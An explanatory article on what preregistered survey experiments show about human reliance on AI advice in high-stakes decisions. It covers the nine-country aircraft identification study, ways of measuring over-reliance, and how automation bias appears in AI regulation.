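# What preregistered survey experiments can and cannot show about human reliance on AI in high-stakes settings

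## What is a survey experiment on reliance on AI, and why run one?

A survey experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, description or task and then compare the answers. Political scientists and other researchers use the method to study how much people rely on artificial intelligence (AI) in high-stakes decisions. In a typical experiment, respondents read about an invented situation, such as an aircraft that may be friendly or hostile, and decide which it is. Researchers then randomly assign them advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and respondents may change their answers. Because the situation is invented, a wrong answer harms nobody.

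Survey experiments on reliance on AI usually don't recruit the people whose conduct matters most. These are operators, whose job is to make the decision that an AI system supports, such as the crew of an air-defence battery, a radiologist, or a judge who sees a risk score. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries to learn how AI will shape decisions in national security. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy for future officers. Cadets are closer to operators than the general public is, but they are still students.

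### Trust, reliance and error

Reliance on AI means acting on a system's advice or output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A driver may distrust her navigation app and still rely on it by taking every turn it shows. Writers in the field do not always distinguish the two. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance on a system under uncertainty and limited control.

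Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, as far as she can tell them apart. We can therefore learn little about whether reliance is appropriate from how often people accept advice alone, and Irlenbusch stresses that their behaviour has to be compared with evidence of how well the system performs. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that following it would be better. Kahn and colleagues point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, although a person with a strong automation bias can hardly be averse as well. Rejecting algorithmic advice is also not always a mistake, since some people do so on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity.

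Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the driver turns into a closed street because the route on the screen runs through it, although she has just passed the barrier. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when she misses her exit while the app is silent. If an experiment always gives participants advice, they can make only commission errors. The aircraft task does this, so it covers only one of the two kinds of error that the term "automation bias" originally included.

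### From the flight simulator to the questionnaire

The vocabulary comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, began to study how automated aids affect the people who monitor them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students also had an automated aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

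The aid displayed nothing on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid displayed a wrong instruction, which the instruments contradicted. The students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never followed it.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be infallible, so they relied on it too much despite their low trust in it. Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. A designer who looked only at the total would have seen this improvement but missed the new kind of error that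 the aid introduced.

The eighty participants were undergraduates working for course credit, not airline crews. In a separate study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Skitka's report also contains three studies without simulated flights. Participants read a scenario about an airplane, a car or a nuclear power plant, which presented the automated information and the other readings equally plainly, and chose what to do. Skitka wanted to know whether people commit errors because they never look at the other instruments or because they look and discount them. A written scenario could separate these explanations where a busy simulator could not, and responding to one is very nearly a survey task.

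A separate line of research, much of it online, studied how people take advice. In a common design, participants make an estimate, see a recommendation and may then revise their estimate. Irlenbusch describes the two best-known results: Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, while Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that in some settings people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Later reviewers have mostly concluded that avoiding or preferring algorithms depends on the context and is not a fixed trait.

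Political scientists brought large national samples to this research and extended it to subjects such as war. A sample is representative if its make-up matches a stated population on chosen characteristics, such as age and sex. Horowitz and Kahn criticized the existing evidence for coming mainly from small American samples and seldom covering military uses. They also preregistered their study. Researchers preregister a study by filing a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before they see the data.

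### What random assignment contributes

Suppose an ordinary survey found that most people who accept an algorithm's advice had read that experts tested it thoroughly. Reading about the testing might have persuaded them, or they might already have liked algorithms and gone looking for such reports. A survey experiment rules out the second explanation by randomly assigning people to read about either a well-tested algorithm or a barely tested one. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, so a gap in their answers too large for chance must come from the description.

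Mosier and colleagues varied how far they held pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Looking back over the data, they then found that pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable prevents automation bias, because the researchers had not assigned that feeling. Conscientious pilots may simply check more and also describe themselves as accountable.

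The same caution applies inside a survey experiment, because randomisation covers only what the researcher controls. Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the adviser and the description of its competence, but they could only measure respondents' background in AI, which was the subject of their main hypothesis. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to be soldiers, so any comparison of cadets with civilians leaves open which of the many differences between them explains the result.

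### Why not watch the operators?

Studying operators at work instead is difficult because there are few of them and their employers guard access to them. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. For a study across nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn judged that the attitudes of national elites would be hard to gather and combine, since each country's elite has its own biases.

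Real errors are also rare, and nobody can ethically stage them. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The accidents began with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings played a part. According to Kahn and colleagues, the opposite happened in 1988, when the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the plane down. These cases show that over-reliance and under-reliance can both kill, but not how common either is or which of the several causes made the difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias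 errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The aids that invite the most misplaced reliance therefore also give researchers the fewest failures to study.

A survey experiment avoids these problems. Researchers can give thousands of people the same scenario and supply wrong advice as often as they like without hurting anyone. But external validity is in doubt, because the results may not hold for people, tasks, outcomes and settings other than those studied. Irlenbusch therefore treats laboratory and online experiments as good evidence of mechanisms (what changes reliance and in which direction), but as much weaker evidence of how large an effect will be elsewhere. Field experiments give a better view of behaviour in its natural setting, but their estimates may hold only for the organisation and task studied.

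### The rules that name automation bias

Lawmakers and diplomats have written the psychologists' term "automation bias" into their texts. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The duty is not yet binding. An amending law has moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

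The article demands awareness. Nearly all of Skitka's students who had the aid could report afterwards that it was fallible, yet they followed its wrong instructions most of the time. If overseers at work resemble them, a provider could satisfy the article's wording without preventing such errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the drafters put the burden on providers, although the bias also arises from the context in which people use a system. Enforcement is also uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when an overseer has recognised automation bias as an open problem. An experiment that measured the bias reliably would be an obvious candidate for a compliance test, provided that its results applied to overseers' actual work.

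The texts on military AI are less binding. Under measure G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should train personnel who use AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and close to 60 nations had backed it by October 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Its endorsers began meeting in plenary and in working groups, but this process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. At a summit in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present backed a separate declaration that also called for training personnel. The United States and China did not back it, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China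 opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

The term also appears in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote the draft of May 2025, under which states would "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and its mandate ends this year. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that some states consider existing law sufficient and see no need to negotiate.

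### Two inferences

Using survey experiments to judge such rules requires two inferences, one of which is from how the public behaves to how operators would behave. Horowitz and Kahn defend this inference on several grounds. They argue that the public is often a good proxy for elites where theory gives no reason to expect a difference, and that elites do not yet have decades of experience with AI that would set them apart. They add that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft with decision aids, and they see no reason to assume that those personnel would do it differently from anyone else. These are reasons to expect similarity, not observations of it, and trained operators have at least practice, procedures and superiors that members of the public lack.

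The other inference is from how people answer a survey to how they act when lives or liberty are at stake. Stated reliance is what people say they would do with AI advice, while actual reliance is what they do with it when the decision is real and they must answer for it. The aircraft task is between the two. A respondent who changes "hostile" to "friendly" after seeing the advice has taken it rather than just said she would, but she will never have to explain the decision to anyone. To find out whether she would do the same on duty, a researcher needs to study people making real decisions, and the survey was run because such people are hard to study.

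## How does the airplane identification experiment work, and what did it find?

In the aircraft task, respondents judge whether an airplane belongs to their own military or an adversary's by the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. A guide shows which shapes belong to which side, so they don't need to know anything about real aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022, released the results in a preprint in June 2023 and published the final version in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024.

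### From the first picture to the final answer

A respondent begins with five practice rounds. She sees the whole airplane, has as long as she likes, and learns after each answer whether she was right. The practice teaches her the task and gives her an idea of how good she is at it. The researchers later use her practice score as a measure of self-confidence.

Ten experimental rounds follow. The respondent now has only 10 or 7 seconds, and something covers part of the airplane. The first five rounds are easier, and Kahn and colleagues explain that a careful respondent can still work out the right answer in them. In the last five, one of the three features may be completely hidden, leaving her no way to check her answer or anyone else's.

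After the respondent answers, a "team member" offers an identification. On an example screen that Kahn and colleagues reproduce, she reads that a human analyst who is still in training has identified the airplane as friendly. Below that, she sees a reminder that she also answered "friendly" and a request for her final answer. She may keep her first answer or change it, and the researchers record any change as a switch.

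The experiment randomly varies three things about the advice in each round: whether the adviser is an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it has "undergone extensive testing and training" to identify airplanes in these conditions or is "still undergoing testing", and whether its advice is right or wrong. These make eight conditions, and the wording for human and algorithm differs only in the name of the adviser. The ninth condition is a control without advice, in which the respondent reads that her team could not reach her and her first answer stands.

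The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong under every label, so an algorithm that had supposedly been tested extensively was wrong as often as one still in training. Respondents had no easy way to discover this, since Horowitz and Kahn describe feedback only for the practice rounds. If respondents followed the well-tested adviser more often, the description must be the reason, because the two advisers performed equally well. But respondents who gave more weight to a well-tested system, as they might reasonably do at work, gained nothing by it.

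### Who took part

The sample consisted of 9,016 adults, about 1,000 from each of the nine countries. YouGov ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it in the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each country's sample represented its adult population, except in China and Russia, where the samples represented only urban adults.

Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had published a national AI strategy and where a survey firm could reliably draw a good sample. They also wanted the countries to vary in AI investment, region and political system. All the countries have some stake in AI, so the results describe people in fairly rich or powerful states, not the world's population.

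### Four hypotheses and how to measure them

The main hypothesis concerns respondents' background in AI, meaning their familiarity with it, experience using it and knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with the least background to be relatively averse to AI, people with a middling amount to rely on it too much, and people with the most to rely on it about as much as they should. Hypothesis 2 was that people who trust AI more would be more likely to follow its advice. Hypothesis 3 was that respondents would follow an adviser, human or AI, more readily if they read that it had gone through more testing and training. Hypothesis 4 was that people confident in their own ability at the task would pay less attention to advice. Only hypothesis 3 concerns something the researchers assigned at random.

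The questions about AI came after the ten rounds, so they could not influence how respondents treated the advice. However, the task may have influenced the answers, since someone who has just noticed an algorithm's mistake may think less of algorithms.

To measure familiarity, the survey asked about respondents' exposure to AI, from hearing about it in the news to extensive experience in research or development. To measure experience, it asked whether they could program, and whether they had used certain applications and thought that these used AI. The applications listed by Kahn and colleagues range from translation websites and film recommendations to self-driving cars. The closest item to today's AI assistants is a chatbot "that offers advice or customer support".

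Two quiz questions tested knowledge. One asked which of several statements about AI were correct, and the other asked respondents to pick out the types of AI from lists such as "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning" and "Signal Learning, Concept Learning and Rule Learning". Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions entirely correctly. Horowitz and Kahn therefore gave knowledge less weight than the other two components when they combined them into an index:

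AI background = 2/5 × familiarity + 2/5 × experience + 1/5 × knowledge

Each component runs from 0 to 1. A respondent who scores 0.25 on familiarity, 0.4 on experience and 0 on knowledge gets 0.10 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.26, close to the average of 0.23. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so a score near the middle of the scale was unusual.

For trust, respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". The answers add up to a score between 0 and 28, and the average was 16. Many respondents held both hopes and fears. About 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 46% that it is on balance more accurate than humans, while 43% considered it dangerous and 36% sinister. About 18% of respondents have no trust score, presumably because they answered "don't know" to at least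 one statement.

### What respondents did

Respondents identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice airplanes correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. They could see the whole airplane and had no time limit, and it is unclear from the score alone whether they found the task hard or paid it little attention. Either way, the typical respondent was weighing advice that was no better than chance against their own judgment, which was only slightly better.

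Respondents switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That percentage is based on all such rounds, including those in which the advice agreed with their first answer and gave them no reason to switch. Horowitz and Kahn used regressions to estimate what made switching more or less likely. The regressions hold characteristics such as age, gender, education and country constant, and account for each person giving up to ten answers.

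As predicted, respondents switched more often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing, by 1.7 percentage points if it was an algorithm and 1.6 points if it was a human. Both effects are statistically significant but small. Women switched about 3.5 points more often than men, a difference twice as large, although none of the hypotheses concerned gender.

In harder rounds, switching rose by 3.5 points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice. It is sensible to rely more on advisers when one can see less, if the advisers can see more. However, the harder rounds always came last, after five rounds with advisers, so respondents may have become tired or used to taking advice. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of difficulty.

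By contrast, respondents who did better in the practice rounds switched less often. For each additional airplane they had identified correctly, they switched about 1.1 percentage points less often after AI advice and 0.8 points less often after human advice. With AI advice, respondents who had got every practice round wrong switched in over 25% of rounds, while those with a perfect score switched in 18%. The one exception was advice from the extensively tested human analyst, which respondents switched after about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

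Horowitz and Kahn take this as support for the hypothesis about self-confidence. Practice scores varied only slightly more than they would have if everyone had guessed (a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with 1.12 for pure guessing), so luck must explain much of the difference between high and low scores. The scores can still reflect how capable people felt, because a lucky guesser saw the same encouraging feedback as a skilled observer. But few respondents were much better than chance, so the result cannot show that people who are really better at a task rely less on advice.

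### Did respondents prefer the algorithm?

Horowitz and Kahn report that respondents switched their answers more often for a human adviser than for an algorithm when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in training. The researchers suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards, and that even an unfinished algorithm may seem preferable to an untrained analyst.

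This reversal, with respondents favouring the human under one label and the algorithm under the other, can only be slight. It would require the testing label to matter more for human advice than for AI advice, but the regressions show nearly equal effects of 1.6 points for human advice and 1.7 for AI advice.

In another of the preprint's regressions, respondents switched 4.5 percentage points more often when the adviser was an algorithm, but this gap is about what we would expect if they had no preference between advisers. The regression covers all 90,160 rounds, apparently including the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. The control rounds make up a fifth of the rounds without AI advice and lower their average. If respondents switched in exactly 23% of rounds with either kind of adviser, the rounds without AI advice would average 0.8 × 23% = 18.4%, and AI would appear to be ahead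 by 4.6 points.

The evidence on trust also gives the hypothesis only mixed support. Horowitz and Kahn report that respondents who trusted AI more switched more often after its advice, although the relationship was not linear. The testing label mainly affected people with above-average trust, and the researchers infer that people consider how well a system has been tested only once they are open to AI in general. Yet in all four regressions that include a score for sentiment towards AI, its coefficient is negative. If a higher score means a more favourable view, this is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

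### The rise and fall with AI background

The result that Horowitz and Kahn stress most is the relationship between AI background and switching. When they simply averaged the responses to AI advice, switching rose from the lowest index scores to a peak near the average score, then fell and levelled off. They also fitted regressions for the index and for each of its components, and used them to predict how often otherwise average respondents would switch after AI advice:

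| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

A regression can produce a hump like this if it includes both the index and its square. The published coefficients are 1.289 for the index and −1.547 for the square. Writing B for a respondent's index score, her background changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

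1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

At low scores, the first term is larger, so switching rises with background. The second term grows faster, and the curve turns down at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. This is well above the peak in the simple averages, and more than three quarters of the respondents score below it.

The evidence that switching falls among the best informed is weaker than it appears in the table. The coefficients yield the 16% at the upper end for an index score of 1, but the highest score in the preprint's summary statistics is 0.86, for which they yield about 19%. That is only about one point below the prediction for people with no background. The prediction for the highest knowledge score is also weakly supported, because so few people answered both quiz questions correctly. The index regression uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice. It controls for political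 ideology and sentiment towards AI, and many respondents have no score for one or the other.

### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In a 1999 paper, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability because they cannot recognise their own mistakes. Sanchez and Dunning later described a "beginner's bubble", in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident about it.

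Applied to AI, the argument is that people who know nothing about the technology are wary of it and tend to ignore its advice. With a little exposure, they come to think they understand it before they have learned where it fails, so they follow it too readily. With much more exposure, they learn its limits as well as its uses and begin to check its recommendations. This overconfidence is about AI, whereas confidence in one's own ability to identify airplanes should make a person less inclined to take advice.

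The survey asked what respondents had heard, used and knew, but not how well they thought they understood AI, so it did not measure this overconfidence directly. To show that a beginner's bubble explains the result, the researchers would need to find that people in the middle of the index overrated their understanding and that those who overrated it most also switched most. Without that evidence, other explanations remain possible. For example, people with middling scores may regularly use translation and recommendation services, find them helpful, and extend that good opinion to an algorithm that identifies airplanes.

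The preprint's appendix has some more direct evidence on whether the best-informed respondents used the advice well. Horowitz and Kahn looked at rounds in which respondents switched their answer to match the advice, and counted how often the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one rather than the reverse. Among respondents who had got fewer than 60% of the practice rounds right, those with little AI background improved their answer in only about half of their switches after AI advice. That share rose to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

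The advice was right only half the time, so these respondents must have been able to tell good advice from bad to some extent, presumably by looking at the airplane again. Experience with AI may teach people to check its output. A simpler possible explanation is that people who know more about AI are more attentive or better at tasks like this. Few respondents had high index scores, and fewer still also had low practice scores, so the 70% figure probably comes from a small number of people.

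### The limits that Horowitz and Kahn name

People with more background in AI also tend to trust it more, and Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that they could only partly separate the two. Some of the effect they attribute to background may therefore come from trust, or vice versa.

They also name three limits on how far the findings extend. They had no civilian scenario to compare with the military one, so they could not tell whether the military setting made any difference. They surveyed the public and recommend that others study elites and people who work in national security. They used a single task, although automation bias and algorithm aversion may vary across military tasks. The later study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues has different respondents but the same scenario and task.

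## How is reliance computed from people's answers?

Researchers can compute the common measures of reliance from four facts about each aircraft round with advice: the respondent's first answer, the advice, her final answer and which side the airplane was on. The measures differ mainly in which rounds they count, so the same behaviour can give an error rate of 10% or 67%, depending on the measure.

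Suppose that two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, judge the same 20 airplanes. Each gets the same 12 right at first, and their adviser gets 14 right. They then switch as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Rounds | Anna switches | Ben switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so the advice contradicts the first answer whenever exactly one of them is right. This happens in ten of the 20 rounds, and Anna and Ben each switch in five of those. Anna follows half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, while Ben follows only right advice, so Anna finishes with 13 correct answers and Ben with 17.

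### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the advice:

Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all rounds with advice

Anna and Ben each agreed with the adviser in 15 of 20 rounds, an agreement rate of 75%. But in 10 of those 15 rounds, each had agreed with the adviser from the start, so they would have scored 50% without reading the advice.

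The overlap can be even larger in real experiments. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict from university students' records whether each student would graduate or drop out. People in a pilot study were right about 70% of the time, and the simulated AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. If people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, a participant who never looks at the AI's prediction will still match it in about 59% of cases (0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27). An agreement rate of 65% would therefore indicate very little influence.

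Switching is better evidence of influence, because the respondent has to change her mind:

Switching rate = changed answers / all rounds with advice

Switching given disagreement = changed answers / rounds in which the advice contradicts the first answer

The second formula assumes that nobody changes an answer that the adviser has confirmed. Anna and Ben never do, so their switching rate is 5/20 (25%) overall and 5/10 (50%) when the adviser disagrees with them. Spillner and colleagues use the rate given disagreement. The overall rate depends partly on how often the adviser contradicts people. If a respondent and her adviser are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 18% of rounds. She could switch every time they disagree and still have an overall rate of 18%, which is lower than Anna's.

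Both rates require a first answer, and asking for one may change how people treat the advice. Spillner and colleagues compared participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with others who saw it immediately, and report that those who answered first accepted more wrong advice. They had expected that answering first might protect people from wrong advice, as Buçinca and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment. The two experiments used different tasks, so the general direction of the effect is still unclear. The aircraft task always asks for a first answer, so its switching rates may not apply to a display that shows operators a recommendation straight away.

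### Weight of advice

Some experiments ask for a number, such as the chance that an airplane is hostile. A respondent can then move part of the way towards the advice, and researchers compute how far she goes:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Anna first puts the chance at 30%, reads that the adviser puts it at 80%, and revises her answer to 50%. She has moved 20 of the 50 points between her first answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, prints this fraction upside down. With that version, Anna's weight would be 2.5, and the weight for a person who ignored the advice would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

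With two options, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined when the advice matches the first answer. Its average over the remaining rounds is the switching rate given disagreement, which is 0.5 for both Anna and Ben.

A numerical answer can also reveal influence that a two-option question misses. If Anna is 90% sure that an airplane is friendly and contrary advice lowers this to 55%, she will still answer "friendly", and the aircraft survey would record no switch. But the weight becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 78%, hears 80% and settles on 84% has a weight of 3, although her answer changed by only 6 percentage points.

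### Switching when wrong, holding when right

So far, every measure gives Anna and Ben the same score, although Ben used the advice far better. None of the formulas takes into account whether the advice was right. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do, and Raees and Papangelis found them in about half of the experiments they reviewed:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / rounds in which the first answer is wrong and the advice right

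Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / rounds in which the first answer is right and the advice wrong

Anna scores 3/6 and 2/4, so 50% on both. Ben scores 5/6, or 83%, and 4/4, or 100%. (The review's formula for relative self-reliance also contains a misprint. It has the same sum above and below the line, so everyone would score 100%.)

The two scores have to be read together, because a respondent who switches to the AI's answer whenever it contradicts hers has perfect AI reliance and no self-reliance, and one who never switches has the reverse. We can find out whether someone can tell good advice from bad by comparing how often she switches when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Anna switches 50% of the time in both cases, while Ben switches 83% of the time when the advice is right and never when it is wrong.

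*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why researchers need both scores. Relative AI reliance was higher when the AI's explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in relative self-reliance. A researcher could claim that examples help people use AI by reporting only the first result, or that they make people gullible by reporting only the second. The simplest account of both results is that examples make people more willing to follow advice, whether it is good or bad.

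The two scores leave out every round in which the advice agrees with the first answer. In two of Anna's rounds, she and the adviser make the same mistake. Without the adviser's confirmation, she might have looked again and corrected herself, but neither score measures such false reassurance. The scores also don't show why somebody kept an answer. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

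Computing both scores for one person also requires many rounds. In the aircraft experiment, about 4.4 of a respondent's ten rounds come with AI advice, and the advice contradicts her in about half of those. That leaves roughly one round for each score, so researchers can compute the scores for large groups but not for individual respondents.

### How much to rely, and when

Anna may have lost points because she followed the AI too rarely or because she followed it in the wrong rounds. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) proposes a way to separate these losses. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, whether or not it is right. It compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker with the same task and information. Part of the shortfall comes from relying on the AI too much or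 too little overall, and the rest comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong.

A simple version of this assumes that respondents look at the airplane again only when the adviser contradicts them, and that a second look always reveals the right answer. In Anna's ten disagreements, an ideal respondent would switch in the six where the advice is right and hold in the other four, finishing with 18 correct answers. Someone who switched only five times, as Anna did, but only when the advice was right, would finish with 17. Anna has 13, so she loses one answer by switching too rarely and four by switching in the wrong rounds. Ben has 17, so he loses only one answer, by switching too rarely.

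Now suppose instead that respondents can see nothing in the partly covered airplane that would help them judge the advice. An ideal respondent who knows the adviser's record can do no better than follow it in all ten disagreements, which gives her 14 correct answers. Someone who switches in half of the disagreements at random can expect 13, which is Anna's score. Anna's only mistake is then relying on the adviser too little. She loses nothing through poor judgment of the advice, because she had no basis for judging it, and Ben's 17 correct answers must be luck.

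Anna's answers are the same in both cases, so we cannot diagnose her mistake without knowing what she could see. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked for automation bias only in the easier aircraft rounds, where respondents could check the answer.

People can also score better on "appropriate reliance" without getting better at judging advice. If an AI is right more often than not, people's scores will rise when they follow it more often, even blindly. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations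 helped people tell the two apart.

### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 qualified. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement rates, eight reported switching rates, and only one used weight of advice. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because none of these measures shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately. The nine-country experiment would not have qualified on the basis of its main outcome.

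The reviewers also found three competing views of what counts as appropriate. The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer, and ten experiments take it. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' view, which also considers the first answer but leaves out rounds without disagreement. Two concentrate on whether the technology's influence over the person did good or harm, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view. The same round can have a different name under each:

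| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

When Anna corrects a mistake by following good advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view. With only two options, every correct final answer counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view, so Anna would score 65% and Ben 85%, the same as their accuracy.

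Even researchers who use the same word may divide by different numbers. Anna follows wrong advice away from a right answer twice, and in two more rounds she keeps a wrong answer that the adviser shares. Her error rate could be any of these:

| Errors counted | Rounds counted | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong advice | All rounds | 2/20 = 10% | 0% |
| Switches to wrong advice | Rounds with disagreement | 2/10 = 20% | 0% |
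| Switches to wrong advice | First answer right, advice wrong | 2/4 = 50% | 0% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice | All rounds with wrong advice | 4/6 = 67% | 2/6 = 33% |

The formula for overreliance in the review's appendix gives 20%. Spillner and colleagues define overreliance as the rate at which people accept incorrect advice, which gives 67%. Raees and Papangelis also define the switching rate inconsistently. Their text divides the number of switches by all decisions, which gives Anna a rate of 25%, but their appendix divides it by initial disagreements, which gives 50%.

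Kahn and colleagues' results include a similar gap. They report that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of 1,592 rounds. That total is about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their regression, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, predicts 18.2% for the same group. Neither figure is an error, but anyone comparing either with a rate from another experiment needs to know which rounds it covers.

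All these formulas require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has none, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it. A person who accepts three paragraphs of an AI-drafted report and rewrites the fourth has relied on the system to some extent, but none of these formulas can measure how much or determine whether she was right to do so.

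### What 23% means in the nine-country experiment

Respondents in the nine countries switched their answers in 23% of rounds with advice, but the advice disagreed with their first answer in only about half of those rounds. The advice was right half the time regardless of what the respondent had answered, so it had a one-half chance of contradicting a first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. If respondents switched only when the advice disagreed with them, they did so in 23% / 0.5 = 46% of disagreements.

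That is an upper limit, because some respondents may have changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, through carelessness or second thoughts. Every percentage point of such switching lowers the rate given disagreement by one point:

Switching given disagreement = 46% − switching given agreement

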